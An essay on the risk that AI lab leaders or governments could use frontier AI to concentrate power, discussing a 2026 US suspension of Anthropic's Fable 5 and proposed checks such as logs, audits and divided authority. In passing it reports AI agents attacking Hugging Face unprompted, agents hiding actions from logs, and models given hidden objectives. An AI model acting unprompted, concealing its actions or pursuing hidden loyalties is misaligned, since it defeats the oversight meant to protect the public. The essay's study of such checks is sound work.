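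Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every company would stop almost every new release in the industry. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because Anthropic was defending its own product and said that officials had given it their evidence only verbally.

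The dispute lasted 18 days. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions after Anthropic*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government, according to DW.

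Officials also intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, and OpenAI delayed the model before releasing it. Axios describes this as a second case of "improvised regulation" prompted by fears about hacking, but mentions no formal order or legal authority. If officials only asked for the delay, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because it had seen how the government treated Anthropic.

These cases count against the idea that a chief executive could ignore the state. But the argument about unchecked power is mainly about what happens inside the lab, and in June the government's power was strongest over sales. The government acted on a weakness in a product that was already public, and it would have been less likely to learn of a similar problem in a model that Anthropic used only internally. The order, as Anthropic described it, also left the company's American staff free to use both models.

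A determined leader might also avoid open conflict with governments. Governments already use frontier models for intelligence and military work, and the more they depend on one company, the harder it is to punish that company. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials will still try to punish a company when they have other suppliers.

To take power, the head of an AI company would need reliable AI as well as a weak government, and the labs cannot yet guarantee that their AI is reliable. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. Anyone who used AI this way would have to trust it with tasks that few people could check, and might lose control to the AI. This makes a successful coup less likely, but a failed attempt could be just as dangerous for everyone else.

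### Does state control only move the problem?

If the government took charge of the strongest systems, the head of a company could no longer use them to seize power, but the head of the government might. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about both dangers. Amodei ranks even democracies with advanced AI as a greater danger than AI companies. Democracies have rules against using their armies and intelligence services against their own citizens, but he fears officials could get around these rules with AI tools that need very few people to operate.

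The June order arrived without a detailed explanation, and Lutnick later said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That phrase is vague enough to cover both protection against hackers and a demand that a model favour the government's politics. Nobody has shown that officials made such a demand of Anthropic.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) concludes that a company that ties its strategy too closely to state power can become a target of that power. The paper comes from a Chinese university, and Amodei is an American who wants to deny China chips. It attributes many of his proposals to commercial self-interest, but it also identifies a real gap in his June essay. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States but allow them against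 foreign adversaries, so his protections against abuse cover Americans better than anyone else.

Merging the labs would not solve the problem either. HK01 points out that an organisation with all the best models, researchers and chips would have enormous influence. A merger would end the race between the companies, but also remove the rivals that now limit one another.

Amodei's conclusion that governments and private companies both need limits is better than trusting companies because governments are dangerous. A government has elections, courts and a legislature, but a company's customers cannot vote out its chief executive. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders. He would also give anyone facing government action the right to use AI at least as capable as the government's. Both ideas would help only if the government obeyed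 the courts.

### What would make abuse harder?

A chief executive could privately ask an unreleased model to find ways to discredit a director who wants to delay its release. Such a request would test the main proposed safeguards, even though it is far short of a coup.

One possible check is for a company to publish rules for how its models should behave. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that the model should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Outsiders can compare such rules with what a model does. But the constitution covers Anthropic's mainstream models and not some specialised ones, and a chief executive with enough authority could have staff train a version without the rules. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into a model without changing the published text.

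Logs of a company's internal AI use would show who made each request, if the chief executive could not delete them and somebody else read them. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let one person use large amounts of computing power "in unaccountable ways", and logs would make that promise easier to check. Logs would be less useful if AI agents did most of the work, because few people could read so many records. Agents might also hide some of their actions, which METR and Redwood Research found was possible at OpenAI.

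An outside auditor could read the logs and test the model for hidden loyalties, but would need deep access to do it well. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

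Auditors also need protection from the company they audit. METR worked inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and nobody could have forced Anthropic to invite it. Infobae reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, saying it would protect the three largest labs, and Inc. Russia reports that the founders disagree on key questions. An industry body might be reluctant to investigate one of the people who pay for it, although each lab would have a strong interest in catching the others breaking the rules.

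California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a dangerous model, but the law does not require anyone to check what a chief executive asks the model to do.

**Divided authority.** A lab could require a second person, whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, to approve any powerful internal use of its systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend giving several independent groups access to the most dangerous capabilities, so that nobody has sole access. These measures would slow the work, and each extra group could leak the capabilities or have them stolen. But the other three safeguards depend on divided authority, because a refusal, a log entry or an auditor's warning achieves little unless someone can act on it.

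The boards and trustees above Altman and Amodei provide part of this division of power, since they can remove a chief executive. They would also have to cut off his access to the company's AI systems. At a lab that relied mostly on AI, the staff would have less power to reverse a removal than OpenAI's staff had in 2023, and the outcome could depend on whose instructions the AI accepted. A board would need to settle that question before a dispute began, while the chief executive still had reason to agree.
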